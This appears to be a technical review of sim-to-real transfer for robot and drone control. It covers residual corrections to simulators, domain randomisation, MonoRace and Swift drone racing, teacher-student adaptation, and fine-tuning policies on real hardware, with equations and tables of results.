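The track had seven gates and a lap of 75 metres, and the first drone to finish three laps won. The human pilots had a week to practise on it and flew drones with the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its best time was 17.47 seconds, half a second faster than the best human time, set by Vanover. It gained time at the start, where it reacted sooner, and in tight turns.

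Swift lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower. The policy got no information about the other drone, so a more accurate simulation of solo flight would probably not have prevented the collisions with the opponent. The policy also could not slow down to protect a lead, as the human pilots sometimes did.

To see what the corrections contributed, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with an uncorrected policy, a policy trained with domain randomisation and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. All four finished when the physics was simple and the drone's state was known exactly. When the team added realistic aerodynamics, or the perception errors from the real flights, Swift still finished, with slightly slower laps, but none of the alternatives completed a lap. This comparison favours Swift, because the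 perception errors in the test came from the same Gaussian processes it had trained with. The team therefore repeated the test with noisy perception and gave the alternatives that error model too. The alternatives all got further round the track, but only Swift completed it reliably. These simulated tests don't measure how many real races Swift would have won without the corrections.

The team also recorded the improved policy in flight, fitted new error models and trained again. Lap times in simulation changed by about 0.02 seconds, so one round of correction seems to have been enough on this track.

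### Collisions and deliberately simple simulators

In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) improved a collision simulator using only ten recorded impacts. They wanted to predict how a block resting on a table would move after a robot arm struck it. They first trained a small network, whose inputs included friction and damping, on 100,000 collisions from the physics engine MuJoCo. They then froze the network and found the friction and damping values that best explained the ten real impacts. Finally, they adjusted the network itself for only ten training steps, to prevent it from memorising the ten examples.

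On new impacts with a half-cylinder, the network's predictions were within 10 percent of the measured result 76 percent of the time. The figure was 64 percent for MuJoCo with fitted parameters, so fitting parameters alone did not remove all the error. It was 42 percent for a network trained on the ten real impacts without the simulated ones.

The difference was larger for policies. The task was to knock the half-cylinder along a marked route with repeated strikes. On three routes of increasing difficulty, a policy trained in the corrected simulator succeeded in 8, 5 and 5 of 10 attempts, compared with 4, 2 and 1 for one trained in plain MuJoCo. But each new shape needs its own network. When the arm had to send a block to a chosen spot with a single hit, the correction reduced the position error by 26 to 35 percent but did not improve the angle at which triangular blocks stopped. He and colleagues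 suspect that the cause is the friction that slows a spinning block as it slides. MuJoCo still computes the sliding, so a better collision model can't correct errors in that friction.

A team can also start from a deliberately simplified simulator. In *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, Deng, Li and Hanna (2026) modelled a two-legged NAO robot as a point moving across a flat floor. A correction based only on the point's position and velocity would not work, because a robot standing firmly and one about to topple can have the same position and velocity. The team therefore used a network with a memory of earlier positions and commands. For a maze-walking task, they trained the network on 50 recorded runs, expanded to 200 by rotating and shifting them.

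| Training method | Maze, success on the real robot | Kicking a ball into a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, no correction | 27% | 7% |
| Strong form of domain randomisation | 50% | 40% |
| Older correction that also uses memory | 53% | 37% |
| Deng and colleagues' correction | 73% | 56% |

The older method trains its network only to predict the robot's next position. The new method also trains the network to predict the reward, and removing this requirement lowered success in a simulated maze from 40 to 29 percent. This fits Singh's finding that a simulator's prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how well policies trained in it perform.

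### Scanning the scene

Reconstruction addresses the perception gap for policies that use camera images directly. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Visual Quadrotor Control with Hard Constraints*, Miao, Shen and Mitra (2025) built a simulator called FalconGym from photographs of three small drone tracks. Someone walked around each track with a camera for about five minutes, taking 800 to 1,600 pictures while a motion-capture system recorded the camera's position. The team used these data to train a neural radiance field, a network that stores the colour and density at each point in a space and can render the view from any position. Training took about 13 minutes per track.

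The flight policy learned by imitating an expert controller that knew the drone's exact position. The real drone then flew ten laps of each track with no further training. It passed through 115 of 120 gates (95.8 percent), on average 10 centimetres from the centre of gates with a radius of 38 centimetres.

All five failures happened at the same gate, where the reconstruction had small visual defects. When Miao and colleagues replaced a real image with a defective one from the same position, the policy's command changed markedly. The drone flew at only 1 metre per second, slow enough for a very simple model of its motion to be adequate. These flights are therefore good evidence about the images but hardly test the physics, which a scan doesn't improve anyway because images don't reveal properties such as weight.

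Scanning has since become easier. *Crazyflow* (2026) reconstructs a scene from ten minutes of phone video using Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, soft-edged blobs. Filming, reconstruction and training, again by imitation learning, took less than an hour and a half in total. The team trained on several reconstructions of the same room, which should make a policy less sensitive to a defect in any one of them.

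An ordinary scan also captures only the lighting at the time of the scan. *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) makes the lighting adjustable, so a drone can train in one scanned forest under many lighting conditions. The real drone flew with a single camera and no depth sensor.

### Where a correction stops working

Like all these methods, Swift's error models are reliable only near the data they were fitted to. The nearest-neighbour model always returns an answer, even if the five closest recorded moments come from a different manoeuvre. The Gaussian processes do somewhat better because they fall back on a general guess with a wide spread when they are far from the data, but that guess contains no information about the new situation. Further training also changes how the drone flies, so it can move the drone away from the states where the team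 measured the errors. This seems not to have mattered much on Swift's track, since the second round changed little.

Kaufmann and colleagues write that the errors being corrected depend on the environment, the drone, the track and the sensors, and that the perception system can fail in surroundings that look different from those in training. The human pilots could cope with a change of lighting. The team suggests collecting data under varied conditions, which would require more flights in halls with motion capture.

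A learned correction is more reliable outside its training data when it is added to a good physical model. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) studied one simulated drone flying in the downward airflow of another. The training data were 18 seconds of flight with the drones 0.3 and 0.4 metres apart. A network that corrected a simple model of the airflow also predicted accelerations well at 0.2 and 0.5 metres. Without the airflow model, the network's errors in rotational acceleration were much larger.

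The data also have to come from the right kind of motion. Deng and colleagues could not use random actions to collect data from a simulated humanoid because it fell immediately, so they used a mediocre walking policy instead. More data of the same kind soon added little. In a simulated maze, increasing the number of recorded runs from 150 to 300 improved the success rate by less than 10 percent.

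Swift's method also relies on describing the drone with a short list of numbers, as *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) points out. Finding five similar moments among a thousand is easy when each moment is a couple of dozen numbers, but much harder when each is a camera image. The paper proposes compressing the observations first and correcting the compressed version.

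Later racing drones do without the motion capture that Swift required. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) raced a drone in a hall without motion capture and fitted no residual model. They used a conventional controller and better state estimation, and adapting the gate detector to a new place took as few as 80 hand-corrected images. The drone coped with several lighting conditions, but its best lap in the hall was 5.60 seconds against 5.04 for a professional pilot, who won the head-to-head. MonoRace, which beat human champions, calibrated its camera from its own flights. After a crash or repair, Bahnam and colleagues flew the track with a cautious policy, then adjusted the assumed camera angles until the gates on the map lined up with the gates in the images. For errors in the simulated physics, they relied mainly on training with widely varied parameters.

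## Training on many varied simulations

In domain randomisation, engineers train the policy in many versions of an imperfect simulator, each inaccurate in a different way. Before each episode, the program draws new values for parameters such as the drone's mass or the lag of its motors and keeps them until the episode ends. The policy doesn't receive these values. If it learns to fly all the simulated drones, it has a good chance of flying the real one too.

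Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, define the goal as the policy with the best average score. In the notation used so far,

$$\pi_{\text{DR}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is one set of parameter values, $\nu$ is the distribution the program draws them from, and $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the policy's expected total reward in a simulator with those values. The engineers choose $\nu$, usually as a range around a best guess. For the Crazyflie, a small research drone, *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026) recommends varying mass and inertia by 20 percent either way, thrust by 15 percent and drag by 30 percent.

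Varying a simulation's parameters usually lowers a policy's score slightly during training but raises it when test conditions vary. *GzDRL* (2026) found this in a simulated test of two policies that learned to balance a pendulum on a quadrotor, one with fixed parameters and the other with mass, inertia and motor lag varied by up to 10 percent. The policy trained with variation scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428, but higher over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, 643 against 440. However, scores differed a lot between episodes, and the test conditions were the kind that policy had trained on.

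Engineers can vary the camera images in the same way. In *Deep Drone Racing*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) varied the lighting, background and gate appearance in crude, unrealistic renderings. A network trained only on these images then guided a real drone through gates. The team believed this was the first zero-shot transfer in agile drone flight. The network learned by imitation and chose only a direction and a speed, while a conventional controller flew the drone. Errors in the simulated physics therefore mattered much less than they do for a policy that controls the motors.

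### How the range decides the behaviour

Suppose a simulator has three equally likely settings: still air, light wind, and a drone with one weak motor. A fast policy scores 10 in the first two but crashes with the weak motor and scores −10. A cautious policy scores 7 in all three.

| Policy | Still air | Light wind | Weak motor | Average of all three | Average without weak motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
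| Fast | 10 | 10 | −10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Cautious | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Domain randomisation favours the cautious policy here. If the engineers leave out the weak motor, it favours the fast policy, even though the robot and the reward are unchanged. The result also depends on how often the weak motor appears. If it appears in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the fast policy averages $10-20p$, which is more than the cautious policy's 7 when $p$ is below 0.15.

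Worst-case training ignores these probabilities. It looks for the policy whose lowest score is highest:

$$\pi_{\text{worst}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi}\ J(\pi,\xi)$$

Adversarial training, a common way to approach this goal, uses a second program to search for the parameters or disturbances that most reduce the policy's performance. Suppose the weak motor comes up in 10 percent of episodes. Domain randomisation selects the fast policy because its average is 8, against 7 for the cautious one. Worst-case training selects the cautious policy because its worst result is 7, against −10 for the fast one, and it would do so even if the weak motor came up once in a million episodes. That may be right where a crash is intolerable, but it also means that one implausible setting left in the range can determine how the robot behaves.

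Engineers also add sensor noise in training, which is easy to mistake for domain randomisation, but the two differ in how long an error lasts. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) uses both kinds of error. It draws a delay of between 30 and 40 milliseconds once per episode, but shifts the corners of the gap in the camera image by fresh random amounts of up to 10 pixels. It also changes the thrust by up to 10 percent, with a new draw at every step. Over 100 steps, these thrust errors average out to around 0.6 percent. If the thrust is instead 10 percent too low for the whole episode and the policy commands the usual hovering thrust, the drone sinks by about half a metre in the first second. A policy trained only with the step-by-step errors has had little practice at correcting this.

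### MonoRace

The organisers of the April 2025 Abu Dhabi competition designed the single-camera drone and the track, banned external positioning systems and did not let teams measure the track precisely. TU Delft contrasts this with the earlier races that Swift won, which took place in a laboratory where the researchers controlled the conditions. Without motion capture, the Delft team couldn't measure its simulator's errors as Swift's team had.

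Bahnam and colleagues fitted their simulator to recordings of fast flights. They then randomised 30 parameters around the fitted values, by up to 40 to 50 percent either way for most of their networks. The motors' time constant of 25 milliseconds, for example, could be anything from 12.5 to 37.5. For all but one network, each parameter varied independently, so a simulated drone could have a strong motor on one corner and a weak one on another. A low top motor speed has much the same effect as a drained battery, and a weak motor resembles a damaged propeller, although the simulator has no setting for battery voltage or a chipped propeller. Guido de Croon told Live Science that the variation "ensures that the trained network can control different drones".

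The resulting policy transferred to real flight without further training. It has three layers of 64 neurons and is small enough to run 500 times a second on the flight controller's processor. The separate network that finds gates in the camera image was also trained on varied data, with 500 real images and 3,500 artificial ones made by pasting distorted gates onto pictures of places such as warehouses and car parks.

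MonoRace won the time trial against 13 other autonomous drones. Its fastest run, two laps through 11 gates, took 16.56 seconds by its own timing and 16.59 by the organisers'. It then flew three knockout heats against world champions. The official results list no finishing times for its opponents, presumably because they did not complete the course, and none for MonoRace in the final. The fastest human time elsewhere in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, so MonoRace was well ahead on speed, but the heats seem to have depended on which drone stayed in the air. *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026.

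The team named its networks after their best times in seconds, and the faster ones were less reliable. M23 completed 38 of its 43 flights, and most of its failures came from development work or hardware. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of seven. The fastest, M16, was a retrained version of M17 and flew in the semi-final and final.

M16 trained with narrower ranges for some parameters, including two that limit thrust. Maximum thrust is roughly proportional to the thrust coefficient times the square of the top motor speed. At the bottom of M17's ranges, the first was 40 percent and the second 33 percent below the fitted value, which leaves

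$$0.60\times 0.67^2\approx 0.27$$

or 27 percent of the normal maximum. For M16, both could be at most 15 percent too low, which leaves 61 percent. A policy that must also get very weak drones through a turn has good reason to enter it slowly, so dropping the weakest drones probably helped M16 fly faster, much like dropping the weak motor in the invented example.

The networks differed in other ways too, so randomisation can't explain all of the difference in their performance. M23 had a low speed cap in its reward and trained with gate openings 40 centimetres wide, compared with 55 centimetres for most of M16's gates and 1.5 metres for the real ones. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), by the same group, is a cleaner comparison. It tested controllers for two racing drones of different sizes with their parameters randomised by 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. Without randomisation, transfer failed.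 More randomisation made the controllers more robust but slower. Another network, trained to fly both drones, was slightly slower than the networks trained for just one.

### Measure first, or randomise more?

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* that wide randomisation made a drone follow its path less accurately. They measured four properties of a Crazyflie drone, trained policies in a simulator with those values, and had the real drone follow a figure of eight at up to 1.6 metres per second. With the measured values and no randomisation, the drone was on average 2.8 centimetres off its path. They then randomised one property at a time. They also gave the simulator a value 30 percent too high, to see whether randomisation could make up for a bad measurement. The table gives the average error in centimetres.

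| Property changed | Correct value, ±10% | Correct value, ±30% | Value 30% too high | Value 30% too high, ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.1 | 6.6 | failed | failed |
| Inertia | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor time constant | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust coefficient | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

Every randomised policy did worse than the calibrated one without randomisation. Randomisation clearly helped in only one case, when the thrust coefficient was wrong. It did not make up for a mass set 30 percent too high, even though the range extended 30 percent below that value, to 0.91 times the true mass, and so included the true mass. Chen, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring all the important properties and randomising only sensitive ones that are hard to measure accurately, such as the thrust coefficient. Their framework, SimpleFlight, had less than half the tracking error of two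 earlier learned controllers on the same drone, though they caution that the comparison may not be entirely fair because the controllers came from different simulators and used different inputs and outputs.

In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied the same choice with a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for the real system. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while an engineer with no measurements would have assumed 1.0 for both. They varied the number of measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the width of the randomisation from 0 to 50 percent, and trained ten policies for each combination. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better.

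With no measurements and no randomisation, the average score was −771. Five measurement runs raised it to about −420 and ten to −344, but another forty added almost nothing. With any measurements at all, the policy scored best without randomisation, and the widest randomisation range lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. Without measurements, randomising over a range broad enough to include the true values still scored only −749, and the single policy trained for the whole range was mediocre on any particular pendulum.

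This setup favours measurement because the training simulator used the same equations as the stand-in for reality, with only two numbers unknown, so a better fit could remove any mismatch. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this, and expect randomisation to help more when a simulator leaves out effects such as backlash, delay or contact. They also found that wide randomisation without measurements did help when the assumed values were even further from the truth. The figure of ten measurement runs also depends on their noise level. With twice the noise, the policies needed close to 50.

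Differences between the two drones help explain their different results. The Crazyflie flew slowly, with its position supplied by motion capture, and a simple model described it well. MonoRace flew more than ten times as fast, with forces its formulas did not capture, and had to survive crashes and repairs that changed the drone. Bahnam and colleagues also took measurements before randomising. Their ranges suggest they randomised because they didn't expect the measured values to hold for a whole weekend of racing. For a team with a new robot, measuring what is easy to measure looks like the right first step in either case. How much to randomise afterwards depends on what the simulator can't represent and how much speed or precision the team will give up for reliability.

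### Choosing the ranges automatically

Some methods adjust the randomisation ranges during training. Starting with very wide ranges can stop a policy from learning anything. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore begins without randomisation, waits until the policy succeeds often enough, then widens the ranges, quickly at first and more slowly towards the end. *HORIZON* (2026) saves the policy before widening a range. If the wider range breaks the policy, the method restores the saved version and searches for a better boundary.

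Such methods find out how much variation a policy can cope with, which may have little to do with how much the real robot needs. Recorded data from the robot can help with that. The method that Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse replaces the hand-picked range with a bell curve over the parameters. It chooses the centre and width that make the recorded motions most probable:

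$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_{(s,a,s')}\log\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\left[P_{\xi}(s'\mid s,a)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre, $\Sigma$ describes the width, and $P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that a simulator with parameters $\xi$ gives to the recorded next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that with enough data the centre approaches the true parameters and the width shrinks to zero, so the method turns into ordinary system identification. The proof assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real system exactly and that the data can distinguish between different parameter values. Rizvi and Tomar found that randomisation no longer helped under similar conditions. The proof does not cover simulators with errors that no parameter can fix.

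### How much a randomised policy can lose

Chen, Hu and colleagues proved limits on the loss from training one policy for many simulators. They define it as

$$\text{Loss}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi^*)-J(\pi,\xi^*)$$

where $\xi^*$ stands for the real robot's parameters. Both scores are real-world scores: the best that any policy could achieve on this robot, minus what the randomised policy achieves. Unlike the performance gap, the loss is large for a drone that stays on the floor.

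Suppose there are $M$ equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality, and some policy loses at most $C$ in each. That policy's total loss is at most $MC$. Domain randomisation finds the policy with the best average score, which also has the smallest total loss, so its total is at most $MC$ too. Since losses can't be negative, the policy it finds loses at most $MC$ in any single simulator, including the one that matches reality.

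In the invented example, if the two policies are the only ones available, the cautious policy's losses are 3, 3 and 0. That makes $C$ equal to 3 and the limit equal to 9, three times the policy's largest loss. The limit gets looser as the number of simulators grows. For continuous ranges, $M$ is replaced by one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real robot, plus a small term for the remaining difference. That probability can fall very fast as the ranges widen. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters, for example, divides it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

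To find a value for $C$, Chen, Hu and colleagues constructed a policy that learns about the system it is in as it goes along. For $M$ simulators and a run of $H$ steps, this limits the loss to a constant times

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

where $D$ is a limit on the expected time needed to get from any state to any other. The loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so the average loss per step shrinks as the run gets longer. The policy needs memory for this, because a single observation rarely reveals a hidden mass or friction.

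Most drones don't meet the condition on $D$, because they can't get back to flying after a crash. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that without this condition the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the run. Their proof also assumes that reality lies inside the randomised set and that training finds the best possible policy. The guarantee doesn't explain MonoRace's success, because its network has no memory and its drone could not recover from a crash. The theory is more useful for explaining why adding ever more variation has a downside.

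### Varying the tracks

MonoRace's training varied the drone but kept the track the same. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) report that policies trained on one track completed none of their attempts on tracks not used in training. Human pilots, including non-experts, can usually finish a new track on their first try without crashing.

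The policies each seem to have memorised one path. Green and colleagues tested one policy on its figure-of-eight training track after adding a gate at a point it already flew through. The policy didn't have to change course, but after passing the new gate it became unstable and crashed. Another policy, moved to a different track, turned the wrong way at the first gate because its training track had required a turn in that direction.

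The team then trained one policy on many tracks at once. A program generated each track by drawing random points in space, joining them with a smooth closed curve, and placing gates at even distances along it, facing the direction of flight. It threw out tracks that broke limits such as the minimum spacing between points. When the policy stopped improving on a track, the program was likely to replace it with a new one. It made about 3,000 such replacements during training.

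The resulting policy completed 69.8 percent of its attempts on unseen tracks. An earlier method that also changed the tracks during training completed 2.4 percent. A version that received small camera images, along with the drone's orientation, velocity and rotation, completed 60.8 percent in simulation. Its images were simpler than a real camera's because the next gate was always the brightest.

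The policy that used exact gate positions also completed four human-designed tracks on a real drone without further training. Its real lap times were on average 6.6 percent longer than its simulated ones. In simulation, policies trained specifically for each track had lap times that were on average 14.5 percent shorter than this general policy's, and 27 percent shorter on the track with the greatest difference. After further training on a single track, the general policy was at least as fast as a specialized one, with less than a quarter of the training that a specialized policy needed from scratch.

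The quality of the tracks mattered more than how often they changed. Green and colleagues scored policies by their success rate divided by lap time. Placing the gates completely at random, which produces many tracks that are impossible or of little use for training, cut the score by half. Replacing tracks once progress had stalled raised the score by about 10 percent over never replacing them, while replacing them at random times lowered it by 3 percent. The team has not yet tested moving gates, new obstacles or tracks very unlike those from the generator.

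Giving the policy a memory lowered its best score by 13 percent. The policy receives the positions of the next two gates at every step, so it doesn't need to remember them. This result doesn't contradict Chen, Hu and colleagues' argument for memory, because the policy has no direct input for a heavy battery or a worn motor and can only infer them from how the drone responds to its commands.

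## Policies that adapt to the real robot

A drone with a heavier battery than usual sinks when given its normal hover command. How its policy handles the extra weight depends on which of three designs the engineers chose.

A robust policy always produces the same action for the same observation. If a weak battery makes the drone sink, the policy corrects the lost height as it would any other drop, without taking the battery into account. MonoRace's network works this way. An adaptive policy also has fixed weights, but it receives recent observations and actions as well as the current observation. After half a second of sinking, it can command more thrust than it would at the same height with a normal battery. A policy that is still learning changes its weights in the field, so the same history may later produce a different action. The new weights survive a restart, whereas an adaptive policy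 loses what it has inferred about the battery.

### Teachers and students

An adaptive policy has to work out friction or payload from indirect signs, and a simulator is a good place to learn this because it contains the right answers. Roboticists call these answers privileged information: facts available during training but not to the robot in the field. Teacher-student training uses them as follows:

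1. The program varies the simulated conditions at random and trains a teacher by reinforcement learning. The teacher receives the privileged information along with the usual observations.
2. A student then controls the simulated robot. It receives only a history of sensor readings and actions.
3. At each step, the program works out what the teacher would have done in the student's place.
4. Training reduces the difference between the two.
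5. Engineers copy only the student's side of the system to the real robot.

In step 2, as in DAgger, the student itself controls the robot or drone, so it learns to interpret the sensor readings that follow its own mistakes.

A student can't copy choices that depend on information its sensors don't provide. Suppose its sensor history fits icy ground and dry ground equally well, and the teacher would output 0 on one and 1 on the other. A student that minimises its squared error outputs 0.5, which may suit neither. The student also can't learn to gather missing information from a teacher that already has it and so has no reason to look for it. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), which trains a humanoid to open doors using camera images, therefore adds a round of reinforcement learning in simulation after the student has copied its teacher. The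 refined policy keeps the door handle in view, which a teacher wouldn't need to do if it already knew the handle's position.

### Rapid motor adaptation

The best-known early version is rapid motor adaptation (*RMA*; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), developed for the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. The robot had no camera. The privileged information was 17 numbers: three for the load and its position, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground. A small network compressed them into eight numbers, $z_t$, which the walking policy received along with the robot's state. Reinforcement learning trained both networks together for 1.2 billion simulated steps, which took about a day on one desktop computer.

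The team then trained an adaptation module, $\phi$, to predict those eight numbers from the last 50 states $x$ and actions $a$, which cover half a second:

$$\hat{z}_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}),\qquad \text{minimising}\ \ \|\hat{z}_t-z_t\|^2$$

In this method, the student copies the teacher's summary of the conditions rather than its actions. On the real robot, the student module updates its estimate of that summary about 10 times a second, and the walking policy uses the latest estimate to act 100 times a second.

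The compression matters because different causes can have the same effect. A heavier load and weaker motors may both make a leg lag, and half a second of data may not be enough to tell which is responsible, but the right correction could be similar. In simulated tests where conditions went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed during the run, the compressed version succeeded 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for a version that had to predict the 17 physical values. A robust policy succeeded in 62.4 percent of tests and the teacher, which was given the true values, in 76.2 percent, so the compressed version closed about 80 percent of the gap between those two.

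On the real robot, Kumar and colleagues ran up to five trials of each indoor task. The robot carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although it had trained with no more than 6. With the adaptation module off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms but didn't move forward either. Outdoors, it never failed on sand or mud, crossed a pile of pebbles in 80 percent of attempts and walked down the steps of a hiking trail in 70 percent, though it had never trained on stairs.

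### Longer memories and unfamiliar bodies

Later systems use longer histories. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) used about two seconds of history. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, extended this to as much as 18 seconds, long enough to include a fall and the attempt after it. They trained one policy, without a teacher, on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. Each training episode could contain several attempts, and the reward counted all of them, so the policy could get more reward by using a failed attempt to do better in the next.

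In simulation, the team tested the policy on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained for each robot individually averaged 0.99. Training the general policy took about 500 times as much computation as training one of these.

The real-world tests were more extreme, but they are demonstrations without success rates. When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then walked on three legs after two or three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to swing its thighs widely and move forward. A robot standing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked on its third. Between attempts, the contents of the policy's memory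 changed but the policy's weights did not.

For drones, the closest equivalent is *RAPTOR*, whose single policy flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The policy learned from 1,000 teacher policies, each an expert on one simulated drone, and has only 2,084 weights and a memory of 16 numbers. Across the training drones, a linear formula applied to that memory accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio, so the policy seems to infer how powerful its drone is. On a Crazyflie following a fast figure of eight, its typical error without retraining was 19 centimetres, against 17 for a policy trained for that drone alone.

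It is harder to tell how much adaptation contributes on humanoids, because their policies also use cameras and improved training methods. *SSR* (2026) reports high success rates over 20 real trials on each terrain, and a 40-minute, 1.3-kilometre outdoor walk without a reset or a misstep. *DAMP* (2026) describes a humanoid that completed the 100-metre obstacle course at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games. Results are worse when one misstep ends a long run. In *RPL* (2026), a Unitree G1 completed 6 of 10 return trips over a 50-metre course with slopes, stairs and stepping stones, 3 of 5 with a 2-kilogram load and 3 of 5 without. A separate teacher stage isn't essential. *TACT-ful* (2026) trained a humanoid with ordinary PPO and no teacher, and it coped with centred loads of up to about 15 kilograms in simulation.

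### Continuing to train on the real robot

If a policy can't solve a problem by inference alone, engineers can resume training on the hardware, which is called fine-tuning. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 such training runs on three robots. A Franka arm had to find and lift a cube using a small greyscale image, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands, and a remote-controlled race car had to park at a given spot as quickly as possible.

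All three policies worked in simulation but did worse on the hardware. The arm reached the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car overshot its parking place. The Go1's poor start is weaker evidence of a problem with simulators, because the team had deliberately narrowed its range of speeds in simulation to leave it something to learn.

The team used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that stores old experience and reuses it, whereas PPO discards each batch after a few passes. Reusing experience saves time on a real robot, which can't be copied thousands of times to collect data in parallel, as a simulated one can. Like PPO, Soft Actor-Critic trains a policy and a value network. Its value network predicts the total reward that will follow an action.

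With common settings, further training can make a working policy worse. Suppose the simulator gives the car's tyres too much grip. The value network has learned that braking late earns a high reward, which is false on the real floor. Training still makes late braking more likely because the value network rates it highly. The car then slides into positions that the value network has rarely seen and rates even less accurately. The next update relies on those ratings, creating what As and colleagues call a downward spiral.

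Their analysis gives an approximate limit on how far a bad value network can push one policy update off course:

$$\|\Delta\theta\|\ \leq\ \beta_\pi\,\|C\|\,q^{M}\,\|e\|$$

$\Delta\theta$ is the difference between the policy's actual new weights and the weights it would have had if the value network had fully adjusted first. $e$ is the value network's initial error, and each update reduces that error to at most a fraction $q$ of its previous size. The value network updates $M$ times before the policy does. $\beta_\pi$ is the policy's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, and $C$ measures how strongly the policy's update depends on the value network. If $q$ is 0.9, at most 90 percent of the error remains after one update and about 12 percent after 20. The formula holds only near the point where the value network has settled, so it is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee.

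Three choices kept training stable:

- **Slower policy updates.** The team updated the policy once for every 20 updates of the value network and lowered its learning rate. When both networks updated equally often at the same rate, training was unstable and failed to improve the policy on all three robots.
- **Old data.** Training began with an even mixture of earlier and new experience and gradually shifted to new experience alone. The earlier data could come from the simulator or from previous runs on the robot.
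- **A waiting period.** If no earlier data were available, the robot first collected some with its unchanged policy, for 20 episodes on the arm and 5 on each of the others. The Go1 and the car lost performance without this step, but the arm did not need it.

The slower updates look like the most important of the three, since the waiting period did not fix runs without them. With the full recipe, the arm lifted the cube almost every time after about ten minutes, including resets. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 attempts. But each configuration was run only three times, and a person had to reset the robot after every episode.

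### Seconds and minutes in the air

A drone can't stop for a reset after each mistake, so the fastest methods do most of their learning in a simulator that runs during the flight. *Learning on the Fly* refits its residual model every three seconds from the last few seconds of flight, and retrains the policy in the corrected simulator every five seconds. One update takes about 1.5 seconds of computing because the simulator is differentiable, so the program can calculate directly how a small change in the policy's weights would change the reward.

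The paper compares this system with DATT, an adaptive policy with fixed weights that receives a running estimate of the force disturbing the drone. Both flew in a realistic simulator against a steady push, which was either small (0.5 metres per second squared) or large (2 metres per second squared). DATT had trained with pushes of up to 1 metre per second squared along each axis. The table gives the average error in centimetres.

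| Task and push | Fixed weights (DATT) | Weights updated in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering, small | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hovering, large | 23.1 | 10.5 |
| Circle, small | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Circle, large | crashed | 34.9 |
| Figure of eight, small | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Figure of eight, large | crashed | 13.7 |

Within its training range, the fixed policy hovered about as well as the policy that kept learning and flew the circle much better. Outside that range, only the policy that kept learning stayed in the air on both paths. On a real 190-gram drone carrying 70 grams of extra weight in a fan's wind, two or three updates corrected the hover.

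Ren and colleagues, whose drone also keeps learning in flight, let the system decide how fast to fly. It adjusts a number $\alpha$ that stretches or compresses the timing of the path, to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{speed}}\,\alpha+\lambda_{\text{safe}}\sum_k\Psi\left(\mathcal{E}_k(\alpha)-\mathcal{E}_{\text{th}}\right)$$

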